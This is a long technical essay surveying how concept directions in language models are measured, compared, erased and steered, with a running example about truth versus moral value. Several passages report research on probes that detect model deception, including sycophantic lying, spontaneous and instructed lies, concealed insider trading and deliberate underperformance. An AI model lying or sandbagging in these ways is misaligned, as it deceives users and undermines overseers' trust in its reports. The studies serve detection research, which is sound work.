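In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the method to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a word is about an animal. They reported that related categories in Gemma-2B formed regular geometric patterns, and that directions were orthogonal where their theory predicted. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues reran that analysis with the same code and settings on concepts for which orthogonality should be meaningless or absent.

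Golechha and colleagues first tested emotions. Words for joy clustered around zero on a sadness direction, as the animal words had in the original plots, although one would expect them to score below zero because joy and sadness are opposites. Next, they tested nonsense categories, each with about a hundred unrelated words; one contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". These showed the same orthogonality as the real categories. Finally, they replaced the trained unembedding matrix with random numbers, and the patterns for animals remained.

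In a tiny model with six tokens and six dimensions, whitening makes the six token vectors exactly perpendicular, so any classification of the tokens satisfies the predicted relations, even an arbitrary one. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the vectors perpendicular, but it still equalises the variance in every direction. This raises the participation ratio to its maximum, d. The typical cosine between unrelated directions then falls to 1/√d, or about 0.016 in LLaMA-2, so almost any two directions would give a value near zero.

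Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, trained small models on artificial data generated from three to seven yes/no concepts, some of which influenced one another. Given enough dimensions, the models learned nearly orthogonal directions for different concepts, whether or not the concepts were independent. So near-orthogonality is poor evidence of independence even under the ordinary dot product, without whitening.

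The joy and sadness result is a little less damaging than it looks. In the 2025 extension, a direction for sadness separates words about sadness from all other words, so "bliss" and "toaster" both count as not sad, and a score near zero is correct for both. In the 2024 version, sad-to-happy would be one concept with one direction, and pushing along it in reverse would make the output sadder. But the example shows that results depend heavily on how the researcher defines the concepts. If "morally good" and "morally bad" were defined as two separate categories, they could easily appear unrelated.

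Golechha and colleagues also object that the method works only for concepts that a pair of single tokens can express. They give truthfulness and sycophancy as examples of concepts without such a pair. Even a good pair can be ambiguous, since "king" and "queen" differ in gender but are also different playing cards.

### What survives

The objection does not weaken the evidence that concepts have directions. In a random matrix, u("queen") − u("king") would be unrelated to u("woman") − u("man"). In LLaMA-2, differences like these aligned, even when Park and colleagues left the pair they were testing out of the average direction. There is also no reason to expect a random matrix to separate French from Spanish Wikipedia.

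The blocks of related concepts are weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose the whitened word vectors were all perpendicular and equally long, as they roughly are in an untrained model. The difference between "accepts" and "accept" would still have a cosine of 0.5 with the difference between "accepted" and "accept", because both differences subtract the vector for "accept". That word is in the lists for both verb concepts, so some of the overlap could come from shared words alone. The link between capitalisation and language is harder to explain this way.

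The intervention results need to be split in two. Adding αC⁻¹w_A to the last activation changes B's score by

α (w_Bᵀ C⁻¹ w_A)

This is α times the causal inner product of the two readers. The flat line for "King" against "king" is therefore the same finding as the near-zero value for gender and capitalisation, so the experiment adds no independent evidence that the model treats the two concepts as unrelated. A push along a random direction would probably not have changed capitalisation either.

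Someone who wants to edit a model, though, doesn't need to know why w_B · v_A is small. If it is close to zero, pushing A barely changes B's log-odds at that layer, whether because of the structure of language or because random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are usually nearly orthogonal. A random direction would also leave gender unchanged, so the useful result is that the gender direction turned "king" into "queen" with little effect on the other log-odds. Golechha and colleagues did not rerun these interventions. Their argument shows that we can't infer independence from orthogonality, but the method can still be used to construct writing directions for the final layer.

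The best response so far is to study the pairs of directions that are not orthogonal. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) accept that whitening can produce near-orthogonality by itself. They measured a direction for each of the 28 pairings of eight European languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Most pairs of directions with no language in common were close to orthogonal, and the exceptions tended to follow linguistic similarity. For example, the Italian–Portuguese direction partly separated French from Spanish passages, although neither language was used to compute it.

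When Marinov and colleagues intervened by pushing along a language direction, the log-odds between translated words shifted as expected, but there was only a limited effect on the text the models generated. They attribute the limited effect to how the models split words into tokens and to the fact that each generated word changes the context for the next.

### Log-odds are not probabilities

Some of the original researchers have since criticised their own test. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) point out that the log-odds between two words can stay fixed while the probabilities of both change a lot, because the probabilities of all the words in the vocabulary must sum to one. For example, the log-odds between "King" and "king" may not change even when both words lose most of their probability to "woman".

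They use the prompt "He is my" to show what an ideal edit of gender would do. The probability of "father" should go to "mother", and the probability of "friend" should stay where it was. Adding the reader of a gender probe directly to the activation tends to leak probability to words like "friend". Their alternative, *dual steering*, takes many small steps. Each step Δh solves

Cov(u | h) Δh = ε w

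where ε is a small number and Cov(u | h) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors when each token counts in proportion to its current probability. The 2024 formula, v = C⁻¹w, has the same form, but there every token counts equally. After "He is my", that would give "father" no more weight than a fragment of computer code. In dual steering the writing direction depends on the prompt, and it changes as the push proceeds.

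Park, Nief and colleagues prove that dual steering reaches any target score on the probe with the smallest possible change in the output distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution. If the probabilities also factor into one part for the concept and another for everything else, dual steering preserves the second part as well as possible. In Gemma-3-4B and an image–text model, it changed off-target outputs less than adding the probe's direction did. The advantage was smaller when the direction was a difference of mean activations, for which plain addition often worked fairly well.

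The proof assumes a probe that gives the right probability everywhere, including at activations unlike any in its training data. When the model is nearly certain of the next word, the covariance has almost no variation and the equation may have no solution, so the method adds a small constant to the matrix. Despite these limitations, the result shows that a single fixed matrix can't describe side effects on probabilities in every context.

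### More concepts than dimensions

All of this assumes that a causal inner product exists. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that in realistic cases it can't. Whatever the inner product, at most d directions can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions, so three independent concepts in a plane can't all be mutually orthogonal. A language model may well represent more independent concepts than it has dimensions.

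This means the concepts can't all be perfectly separated, though each overlap can be tiny. Most pairs among even forty thousand random directions in 4,096 dimensions would be nearly perpendicular. It is harder to tell whether many small overlaps add up to an effect that matters in practice.

In Gao and colleagues' account, the change that a given prompt needs is the sum of contributions from many overlapping concepts. This change has a main axis, and the components perpendicular to that axis can help or hinder the target concept. Gao and colleagues think this explains why the same steering vector works on one prompt and fails on another. The name "cylindrical" comes from this picture of an axis with directions around it.

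The experiments used 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2-7B. Shrinking the part of a steering vector perpendicular to a prompt's axis meant it took a stronger push to make the target concept appear, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. Prompts with similar axes did not respond similarly to the same vector. The correlation between the similarity of two prompts' axes and the difference in the push they needed was −0.034. That result fits the theory, but it would also fit many other explanations of why steering is erratic.

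### The middle layers

Lee and colleagues stress that the causal inner product is theoretically justified only at the last layer, where activations are multiplied by the unembedding vectors. The geometry of the output may not carry over to the middle layers. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) gives reason for caution about this.

In that comparison, the researchers steered models towards particular tools, using directions of equal length. At middle layers, a difference of mean activations changed the model's choice of tool more often than a difference of unembedding vectors did, but near the output the order reversed. The researchers did not whiten the unembedding vectors, so this wasn't a direct test of the causal inner product.

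The need for single-word pairs may be easier to overcome. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) estimates a direction from differences between activations, which can come from whole sentences. One of its two options borrows the vocabulary covariance C and gives an activation difference δ the length

√(δᵀCδ)

This is the standard deviation, across all tokens, of the score changes that δ would cause at the output. A difference that barely affects the next word counts as short, even if its ordinary length is large. This measure makes sense at the last layer, but in the middle layers δ may affect the output mainly through later computation, which the formula leaves out.

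### Are truth and moral value causally separable?

For whole sentences, truth seems to vary independently of whether the reported event is good or bad, since reports of either kind can be true or false. "Traders shipped enslaved Africans to Brazil" is true and reports something terrible. Replacing "Brazil" with "Antarctica" makes the sentence false, but the event it describes is just as terrible.

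The theory applies to single words, and truth doesn't qualify as a concept at that level. "Paris" is true after "The capital of France is" and false after "The capital of Italy is", so the word alone doesn't determine the truth value. The difference between the unembedding vectors of "true" and "false" is a valid direction, but it measures whether the model is about to write "true", not whether it represents a statement as true while reading it. "Right" and "wrong" are a worse pair of words to use, because each can refer to accuracy or to morality.

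Moral statements are a special case because their truth and value can be combined freely only if the wording changes. "Cruelty is wrong" and "Kindness is right" are true, while "Cruelty is right" and "Kindness is wrong" are false, which covers all four combinations. But if the wording stays fixed, "Cruelty is wrong" can become false only if the value of cruelty changes. An edit that makes a model treat this sentence as false has therefore changed the model's values, however cleanly the truth direction separates from everything else.

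Many ordinary words also mix description with evaluation. Sometimes the two do vary freely, as they do for spending:

| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Spends little | thrifty | stingy |
| Spends a lot | generous | extravagant |

This table is as complete as the one with "king" and "reine", so a researcher could average the thrifty–stingy and generous–extravagant differences to get a direction for evaluation in which most of the description cancels out.

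"Cruel" leaves one cell empty in a table like this. To call someone cruel is to say that they willingly make others suffer and to condemn them for it, and English has no common word that gives the same description with approval. The description and the evaluation therefore don't vary freely, so they don't meet the definition of causal separability. The difference between "kind" and "cruel" contains both, and changing the inner product can't separate them, because there is only one direction to measure. Philosophers call such concepts "thick", and have long disagreed about whether the description could be separated from the evaluation even in principle.

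A researcher could try subtracting the evaluation direction from the representations of the spending words. The causal inner product can't determine whether a model represents disapproval of stinginess the same way as disapproval of cruelty, which has to be tested empirically.

The developers with the painkiller face a milder version of this problem, because "harmful" describes damage and also implies it is bad. "Hepatotoxic" means damaging to the liver and carries much less judgement, so they would do better to start from sentences about liver damage.

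## Probe transfer and the covariance-weighted cosine

The causal inner product starts from pairs of single words, and truth has no such pair. Probe transfer can be used for truth because it works with whole sentences, and it works at any layer. A researcher trains a probe on examples of concept A, keeps its weights fixed, and checks how well its scores sort examples of concept B. Suppose the developers in the painkiller example train a probe to tell true statements from false ones, and its scores also rank kind acts above cruel ones. Then truth and kindness are linked either in the model's activations or in the examples.

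Researchers have mostly used the test on different domains of a single concept, such as truth in geography and truth in arithmetic. They hope for high transfer, because then one lie detector would work in every domain. The developers hope for low transfer between truth and moral value, but transfer scores can mislead both groups in the same ways.

### Reading the whole matrix

With several domains, the results form a matrix with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. Each cell usually holds an AUROC, which depends only on how the probe ranks the examples, so a wrong offset for the new domain does not affect it. The diagonal, where training and test examples come from the same domain, gives a ceiling for each column.

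Transfer from A to B can differ from transfer from B to A. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, studied two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B. In one, the prompt told the model to deceive. In the other, the scenario gave it a reason to deceive but no instruction. The best probes had these AUROCs:

| Trained on | Tested on instructed | Tested on spontaneous |
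|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous | 0.999 | 0.981 |

The gap widened when the probes also had to distinguish fabrication from omission. Probes trained on spontaneous deception identified every instructed fabrication, but probes trained on instructed deception identified only 16% of the spontaneous fabrications. Luikham suggests that the noisier labels of the spontaneous examples may have kept the probes trained on them from relying on features specific to one setting.

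An AUROC well below 0.5 is also informative, because it means the probe is ranking the examples in reverse. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes in Llama-3.1-8B on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes scored true negated statements as false. In the middle layers the probes transferred well. The early layers mostly carry a signal that flips when a sentence contains "not", and a signal for truth itself becomes dominant later. Someone who tested only layer 7 would have concluded that the model has no common direction for the two kinds of sentence.

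Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, constructed a case where a probe's reversal does not show whether a model has lost knowledge. In a simple game, a model learns a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true answer and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations could be measuring either. With a rival, they are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for the two sum to 1. In a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to lie to every rival, this probe's AUROC for truth was 0.006 on rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the bit perfectly, so the low score did not show that the model had hidden the truth. However, the prompt states the bit, so the second probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt.

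High transfer can mislead too. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on a small Qwen model's lies about geography, science or history and tested each probe on the other two subjects. All six transfer scores were 1.000. But the lies came from the same prompt template in every subject, so the probes may have detected the template rather than the lying.

### The truthfulness-spectrum study

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest version of this test, run mainly on Llama-3.3-70B. The team collected statements that are true or false by definition, by logic, as a matter of empirical fact, or within a work of fiction, plus ethical statements. They also used existing tests in which a model lies while role-playing, conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms.

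They added two harder datasets. For *sycophantic lying*, they asked the model science and mathematics questions and recorded its answers, then asked again with a made-up expert stating a preferred answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, that counted as a lie. The honest examples were cases where the expert agreed with the model's original answer. Llama-3.3-70B switched 8.5% of the time.

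In the *expectation-inverted* dataset, the user asks the model to play a dishonest person, so the user wants a false statement and a true one counts as the lie.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes trained on one type of truth also worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. These probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, and a probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths.

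That score is below chance because the labels are reversed. A probe that had learned only literal truth from this set would score near 0 on ordinary statements. A probe that had learned only whether a statement fits the user's request would score near 1, because true statements fit ordinary requests for facts. The score of 0.28 suggests that the probe learned a mixture of the two, with more literal truth.

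When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. The earlier failures therefore show only that training on one domain didn't find a common direction, not that none exists.

### What failed transfer leaves open

A transfer score applies to one probe, and another probe that is just as good on the training domain may transfer very differently. Jayabahu found two such probes for the same instructed Llama-3.1-8B model, one from the prompt being tested and the other from a slightly different prompt. Both were perfect on conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals their truth AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986.

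Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for the reason in Llama-3.1-8B. Their probe, trained on role-played deception, scored 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. They then restricted the probe to 8 to 15 principal components of the role-play activations, which they chose using labelled examples from the new domain. The probe's weights were still learned from role-play data alone, but the scores rose to about 0.93 and 0.83, close to those of probes trained on the new domains. So the role-play examples contained directions that transfer, and the original probe had mixed them with features specific to role-play.

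More training data doesn't necessarily improve transfer. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), lie probes with the most data and full access to the model averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new types. Transfer held steady up to about 560 training examples and then declined, while performance on the original type kept improving.

The success of a joint probe is also limited evidence of a common representation of truth, because a joint probe can succeed without one. For example, a network might have one number for truth in geography and another for truth in arithmetic, each constant when the text is about the other subject. The geography probe is (1, 0), the arithmetic probe is (0, 1), and neither transfers to the other subject, but (1, 1) works perfectly on both. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be sums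 of specific ones like this.

A stricter test is to leave one domain out of training. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, using seven question-answering datasets and probes that predict whether a model's own answer is correct. Probes trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that dataset. A probe trained on all seven did only slightly worse than the specialised probes, but so did a probe made by adding up the weights of seven separate probes. The imaginary network would produce the same pattern. The joint probe in the truthfulness-spectrum study had also seen examples from every domain it was tested on, so we can't infer from its success how it would do on a new kind of lie.

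For truth and moral value, a score of 0.5 would show that this particular truth probe doesn't detect value, but not that the model stores the two separately.

### The covariance-weighted cosine

Ying and colleagues also checked whether the angle between two probes accounts for how well they transfer. The raw cosine had an R² of 0.56, meaning that it explained 56% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets. Another measure reached 0.98:

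cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test-set activations. Ying and colleagues call this Mahalanobis cosine similarity. "Covariance-weighted cosine" is less confusing, because the Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of Σ. The causal inner product also uses an inverse covariance, but computes it from the vocabulary's word vectors instead of activations.

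The weighting matters because a probe can have large weights on axes where the activations hardly vary. Suppose there are two axes, with variances of 100 and 0.01, and two probes (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their raw cosine is −0.92, so they look almost opposite. But the second axis barely affects either probe's scores. The covariance-weighted cosine is

(100 − 0.25) / (100 + 0.25) = 0.995

and the two probes rank nearly all examples the same way. The activations in the truthfulness-spectrum study had 8,192 dimensions but fewer than 200 effective ones, which left a lot of room for such irrelevant weights. Most raw cosines were close to zero, whether transfer was excellent, as from definitional to empirical truth, or poor, as from sycophantic lying to definitional truth (0.60).

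The covariance-weighted cosine is the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the test set. If h is a test example's activation minus the test-set average, the scores w_A · h and w_B · h have covariance w_Aᵀ Σ w_B and variances w_Aᵀ Σ w_A and w_Bᵀ Σ w_B, which are the terms in the formula.

Ying and colleagues leave open why this quantity tracks AUROC so closely, but the identity explains much of it. B's own probe separates B's examples almost perfectly, so its scores are close to a copy of the labels. If A's scores correlate with that copy, they also sort the examples by label. In an idealised case, B's scores take just two values, one per label, the labels are equally common, and A's scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two classes. A correlation of r then gives

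AUROC = Φ(√2 · r / √(1 − r²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Correlations of −0.3, 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 give AUROCs of 0.33, 0.50, 0.67, 0.79 and 0.92, which is nearly a straight line. In simulations with five artificial data distributions, the covariance-weighted cosine had an R² of at least 0.95 every time, while that of the raw cosine fell as low as 0.01.

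The R² of 0.98 is therefore less surprising than it looks. The covariance-weighted cosine also has little value for forecasting transfer, because computing it requires activations from domain B and a probe trained on B's labels, which are enough to measure the transfer directly. It is mainly useful for explaining why probes with a raw cosine near zero can still agree.

The covariance-weighted cosine solves one problem with raw cosine, which changes with the network's choice of coordinates. An invertible change of coordinates M turns the covariance Σ into MΣMᵀ, which cancels the change in the probe weights, so the covariance-weighted cosine stays the same.

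The covariance-weighted cosine depends on the test set as well as the model. For example, suppose a truth probe and a kindness probe each classify every statement correctly, giving +1 or −1. If half the test statements describe kind acts, and 90% of the kind statements but only 10% of the cruel ones are true, the measure is 0.8. With the same model and probes, it is 0 on a crossed test set, where half the kind statements and half the cruel ones are true. Researchers who report this number for truth and moral value should say how the two concepts were combined in the test set, because otherwise a high value may only reflect which statements they collected.

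Transfer can also be one-sided because it depends on the data. The formula is symmetric in w_A and w_B, but transfer from A to B uses the covariance of B's examples, while transfer from B to A uses the covariance of A's examples.

### Were the truth directions really orthogonal?

Azizian and colleagues had drawn a much more pessimistic conclusion from raw cosines, that models probably have several "geometries of truth" that can't be reconciled. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of their probes had a cosine below 0.5, and pairs with a higher cosine tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59. The probes for two general-knowledge datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had a cosine above 0.7 and transferred well, while those for biology and mathematics differed from the rest.

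A correlation of 0.59 means cosine explained only 35% of the variation in transfer. Ying and colleagues attribute the rest to the choice of measure, because raw cosine counts thousands of axes along which activations hardly vary. Their results make this plausible, although those results come from other datasets and mostly other models. "Orthogonal" was also a strong word for cosines of up to 0.5, which is far above chance in 3,584 dimensions.

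A better measure of angle can't explain away the failed transfer in the seven-dataset study, because the AUROCs don't depend on the choice of inner product. But the reinterpretation does mean that we can't infer separate representations from a low raw cosine.

### How post-training changes the relations

Companies first train a *base model* to predict text, then *post-train* it to follow instructions and behave well as an assistant. Ying and colleagues found that post-training made models represent sycophantic lying less like other falsehoods. Probes trained on non-ethical truths detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. The directions also became less similar, though in two Qwen models this change appeared only when the probes had a stronger penalty on large weights.

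Post-training doesn't necessarily rebuild the representation of truth in general. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the direction for factual truth was very similar in base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and that a direction from the base model could steer the post-trained one. The direction for refusing harmful requests changed much more. The two studies are consistent if post-training leaves the representation of factual truth mostly unchanged but changes how sycophancy relates to it.

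Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. This is still a conjecture, because the same training could have caused the sycophancy and the shift separately. Because of the shift, the developers should measure truth and value in the version of the model they plan to edit.

### Erasing one concept and retraining

Researchers can strengthen the transfer test by removing concept A from the activations and training a new probe for B. If the new probe works as well as the old one, the information about B doesn't depend on the linear information about A. Applying the new probe to other domains shows what else they share.

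*Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), from *Null It Out* (2020), trains a probe for the concept, removes the probe's direction from every activation, and trains another probe on what is left. It repeats this until the probes can no longer detect the concept. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones.

*LEACE* (2023) reaches the goal in one step. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every class. (The proof covers classifiers judged by any convex loss, which includes the one used in logistic regression.) For a concept with two values, the smallest edit that equalises the averages is

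h → h − [w · (h − μ) / (w · δ)] δ

Here μ is the overall mean, δ = μ₊ − μ₋ is the difference of means, and w = Σ⁻¹δ is the covariance-adjusted reading direction. The edit uses w to measure how much of the concept an activation contains and subtracts that amount along δ, whereas ordinary ablation uses one vector for both steps.

Erasure methods can differ greatly in their side effects. LEACE removed part-of-speech information from the language model BERT by taking out 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP took out 360 and still left some of the information behind. Removing that many dimensions can easily damage other concepts, and a researcher might then conclude that B depended on A when the erasure had just removed too much.

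Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one type of truth at a time. Probes retrained on each remaining type still classified their own domain perfectly, so the erased information wasn't necessary for any of those types. But the retrained probes now transferred to only some of the other domains, and which ones depended on the type erased. This suggests that many truth directions are shared by several domains but not all. A simple model fitted to these results gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six domains.

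To find the two extremes, they ran INLP in stages, which they call *stratified INLP*. They first trained probes on all domains together and removed the probes' directions one by one. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. Next, they removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains. Finally, they trained probes on each domain alone. Most of these single-domain probes still classified their own domain well but were near chance on the others.

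So the same activations contain both general and specific directions. But I would be cautious about calling all the specific ones "truth directions", because some could reflect how a dataset's false statements were written.

### When erasure gives the wrong answer

Erasure is unreliable when two concepts are correlated in the examples. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove this for image models, and a simplified version of the argument is short. Let t be the average shift in activations from false to true statements, and c the shift from cruel to kind statements of the same truth value. Let β be the share of kind statements that are true minus the share of cruel statements that are true. The average difference between kind and cruel statements is then

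c + βt

Erasing kindness makes this sum zero. If β is not zero, either the truth signal t has also disappeared, or c now equals −βt and kindness is still detectable among statements with the same truth value. In the earlier example with 90% and 10%, β is 0.8, so any truth signal that survives comes with a hidden kindness signal 0.8 times as large.

He and colleagues saw this in chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube. After LEACE erased the tube from the image representations, probes could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis. The erasure also made the diagnosis harder to read. A modified method that equalises the averages within each diagnosis recovered most of the lost accuracy. The developers could do the same within true and false statements, or use crossed examples, for which β is already zero.

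*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a related problem. Suppose a text uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. You can then infer grammatical number from the verb, even if the model has a separate direction for number and you remove it. To erase all information about number, you would have to erase the verb too. The paper proposes combining the number component of one activation with the remaining components of another, which breaks the correlation before you measure what is left.

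### General directions read well and steer badly

Transfer and erasure show what a probe can read, which may differ from what the network uses. Ying and colleagues therefore used directions from stratified INLP to steer Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the log probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along domain-specific directions widened the gap in favour of the correct answer by 0.05 on average, while steering along the domain-general direction narrowed it by 0.07.

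Their explanation is that the questions test factual knowledge, which matches most of the specific directions, while the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The specific directions that helped did so mostly by making wrong answers less likely. The general direction made both right and wrong answers more likely, especially the wrong ones.

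These effects are small. An increase of 0.05 in log probability makes the correct answer about 5% more likely, and the pushes mostly strengthened or weakened answers the model was already confident in. The experiment also used only one general direction in one model, and a test on sycophancy might have favoured that direction.

Another problem is that INLP finds directions for reading a concept from the model's activations, and these can have little effect when used for steering, as Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness. Steering along a probe's weights can therefore work poorly even if the model uses the information the probe detects. The difference in means between honest and dishonest examples, pooled across all the domains, would have been a fairer test of whether a general truth direction can steer the model.

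## Moving one direction while reading the other

The developers with the painkiller can test separability most directly by changing what their model represents as true and measuring what else changes. Park and colleagues ran a small version of this test at the last layer when they pushed from "king" to "queen". The test is more demanding in the middle layers because every later layer computes with the altered activations.

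### The protocol and the effect matrix

The researcher needs a writing direction v and a reading direction w for each concept. The test then has four steps.

1. Add αv_A to the activations at one layer, for several positive and negative values of α. In separate runs, ablate v_A instead.
2. Record B's probe score at that layer and at later layers.
3. Record B in the model's answers, for example by asking moral questions or by having another model grade the text.
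4. Repeat with each of the other concepts as the one being pushed.

The results fill an *effect matrix*, with a row for each concept pushed and a column for each concept measured. The diagonal holds the intended effects and the other cells hold the off-target effects. Probe scores have arbitrary units, so it helps to divide each column by that score's standard deviation on ordinary text. With invented numbers, the developers' matrix might look like this:

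| Direction pushed | Truth | Moral value | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Moral value | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Past tense | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |

Here, moving along the truth direction changes the moral-value reading 30% as much as it changes the truth reading, while moving along the moral-value direction hardly changes the truth reading.

Ong and colleagues filled the largest matrix of this kind, with 67 columns. For each steering direction, they found the range of strengths over which the model's text did not degenerate and picked five evenly spaced strengths in that range. They generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at each strength, then fitted a line to the graded scores. The slope of the line is the cell's value. One model's matrix took about 128,000 answers.

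Testing a direction at only one steering strength can mislead. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered a Qwen model that could call tools such as web search or ask the user for help. Without steering, the model called no tools in 38% of test scenarios. Steering it towards eagerness to use tools raised that share to 58% at strength 2. At strength 3, the share fell to 26%, and the model made three times as many calls on average as it did without steering. Someone who tried only strength 2 would have concluded that the direction suppresses tool use.

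The effect of moving a direction can also depend on which tokens it is applied to. Yap's direction for autonomy had a large effect when applied to every token but no detectable effect when applied only to the tokens the model generated. Yap attributes this to the model determining whether to act or ask while it processes the prompt. The effect of an ablation can similarly depend on which layers it covers, because later layers can write the removed component back. *From Behavior to Mechanism*, described below, therefore removed its direction at all 80 layers.

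### Where to read B

At the layer of the push, B's score changes by α(w_B · v_A), as the first section showed. Ablation with a unit-length v_A changes it by

−(h · v_A)(w_B · v_A)

The change in B's score varies from one activation to the next, but it is zero for all of them if w_B · v_A is zero. Anyone with the vectors and the activations can calculate it without running the model. If a researcher makes v_A perpendicular to w_B, B's score can't change at that layer, so measuring no change there only confirms that the vectors are perpendicular.

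Probe readings at later layers are informative because they include the intervening blocks' response to the added vector αv_A. But the residual stream also carries αv_A forward directly, so the reading of a later probe with weights w′_B would change by α(w′_B · v_A) even if no block responded. Subtracting that amount from the measured change leaves the part due to the blocks.

Ong and colleagues compared three ways of predicting side effects on the model's answers, using probes four or five layers after the push. The carried-forward term alone, w′_B · v_A, had rank correlations of 0.22 to 0.34 with the measured effects. They then trained a linear map W on ordinary text to predict later activations from earlier ones, and using w′_B · Wv_A instead raised the correlations to between 0.27 and 0.39. Running the push and reading the later probes was not much better, at 0.27 to 0.45. Two measurements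 of the same effects from different prompts correlated at 0.79 to 0.91, so noise in the answers doesn't explain the low correlations, which Ong and colleagues attribute mostly to imperfect probes. Whatever the cause, a probe a few layers after the push is a poor substitute for measuring the effects on the answers directly.

Answers also need interpreting. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) edited the wrist angle represented in MolmoBot, a robot-control model. The robot turned its wrist the opposite way, by about a third of a degree for each degree of a single edit. The edit had changed the model's estimate of where the wrist was, and the model corrected for the supposed error. Likewise, if the painkiller model recommends the drug less often after the edit, the developers shouldn't count that as a side effect on values.

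### Controls

The first control is a random direction of the same size. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) ablated a direction linked to answers that "derail". This reduced derailed answers from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one split of the data and from 23 to 5 out of 50 in the other. Ablating a random direction left 19 in the first split and 23 in the second. In Ong and colleagues' experiments, random pushes changed the grades by about 0.007 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for the median significant side effect.

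Random directions are a weak baseline, however, because they are nearly perpendicular to any given direction and lie mostly along axes where activations hardly vary. A difference of means computed from shuffled labels is a stronger baseline because it follows the variation in the data.

Pushing along the direction for an unrelated concept is an even harder test. About 64% of the variance in Ong and colleagues' matrices came from a single pattern, in which answers became either longer and more elaborate or terser. Pushing many different behaviours moved the model along this pattern. Similarly, Yap found that pushing any of five traits mainly changed how readily the model acted alone instead of asking the user, even though the vectors for two of them, tool use and risk-taking, were nearly orthogonal (cosine −0.017). If a push on past tense shifts the developers' moral-value score as much as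 a push on truth does, they have probably found a general disturbance rather than a link between truth and value.

It's also essential to check that A itself moved, because a direction that has no effect on its own concept may well leave other concepts alone too, whether or not the two are separable. Yap's probes for tool use and risk-taking were almost equally accurate, with R² values of 0.792 and 0.795. The tool-use direction could increase tool use, but the risk direction never produced riskier actions. It only made the model ask the user less, and the model often ended up doing nothing. Ong and colleagues kept only the 47 to 52 directions per model that significantly changed their own target.

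Finally, the text has to stay fluent, because garbled answers can change almost any score. In Yap's experiment, pushing the model along the autonomy direction at strengths above 5 stopped it from making any tool calls.

### Perpendicular directions can still have side effects

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) ran the test on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They steered LLaMA-3-8B and a Mistral model of similar size toward and away from each trait, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers from 1 to 5. They then made the five directions exactly perpendicular and repeated the experiment.

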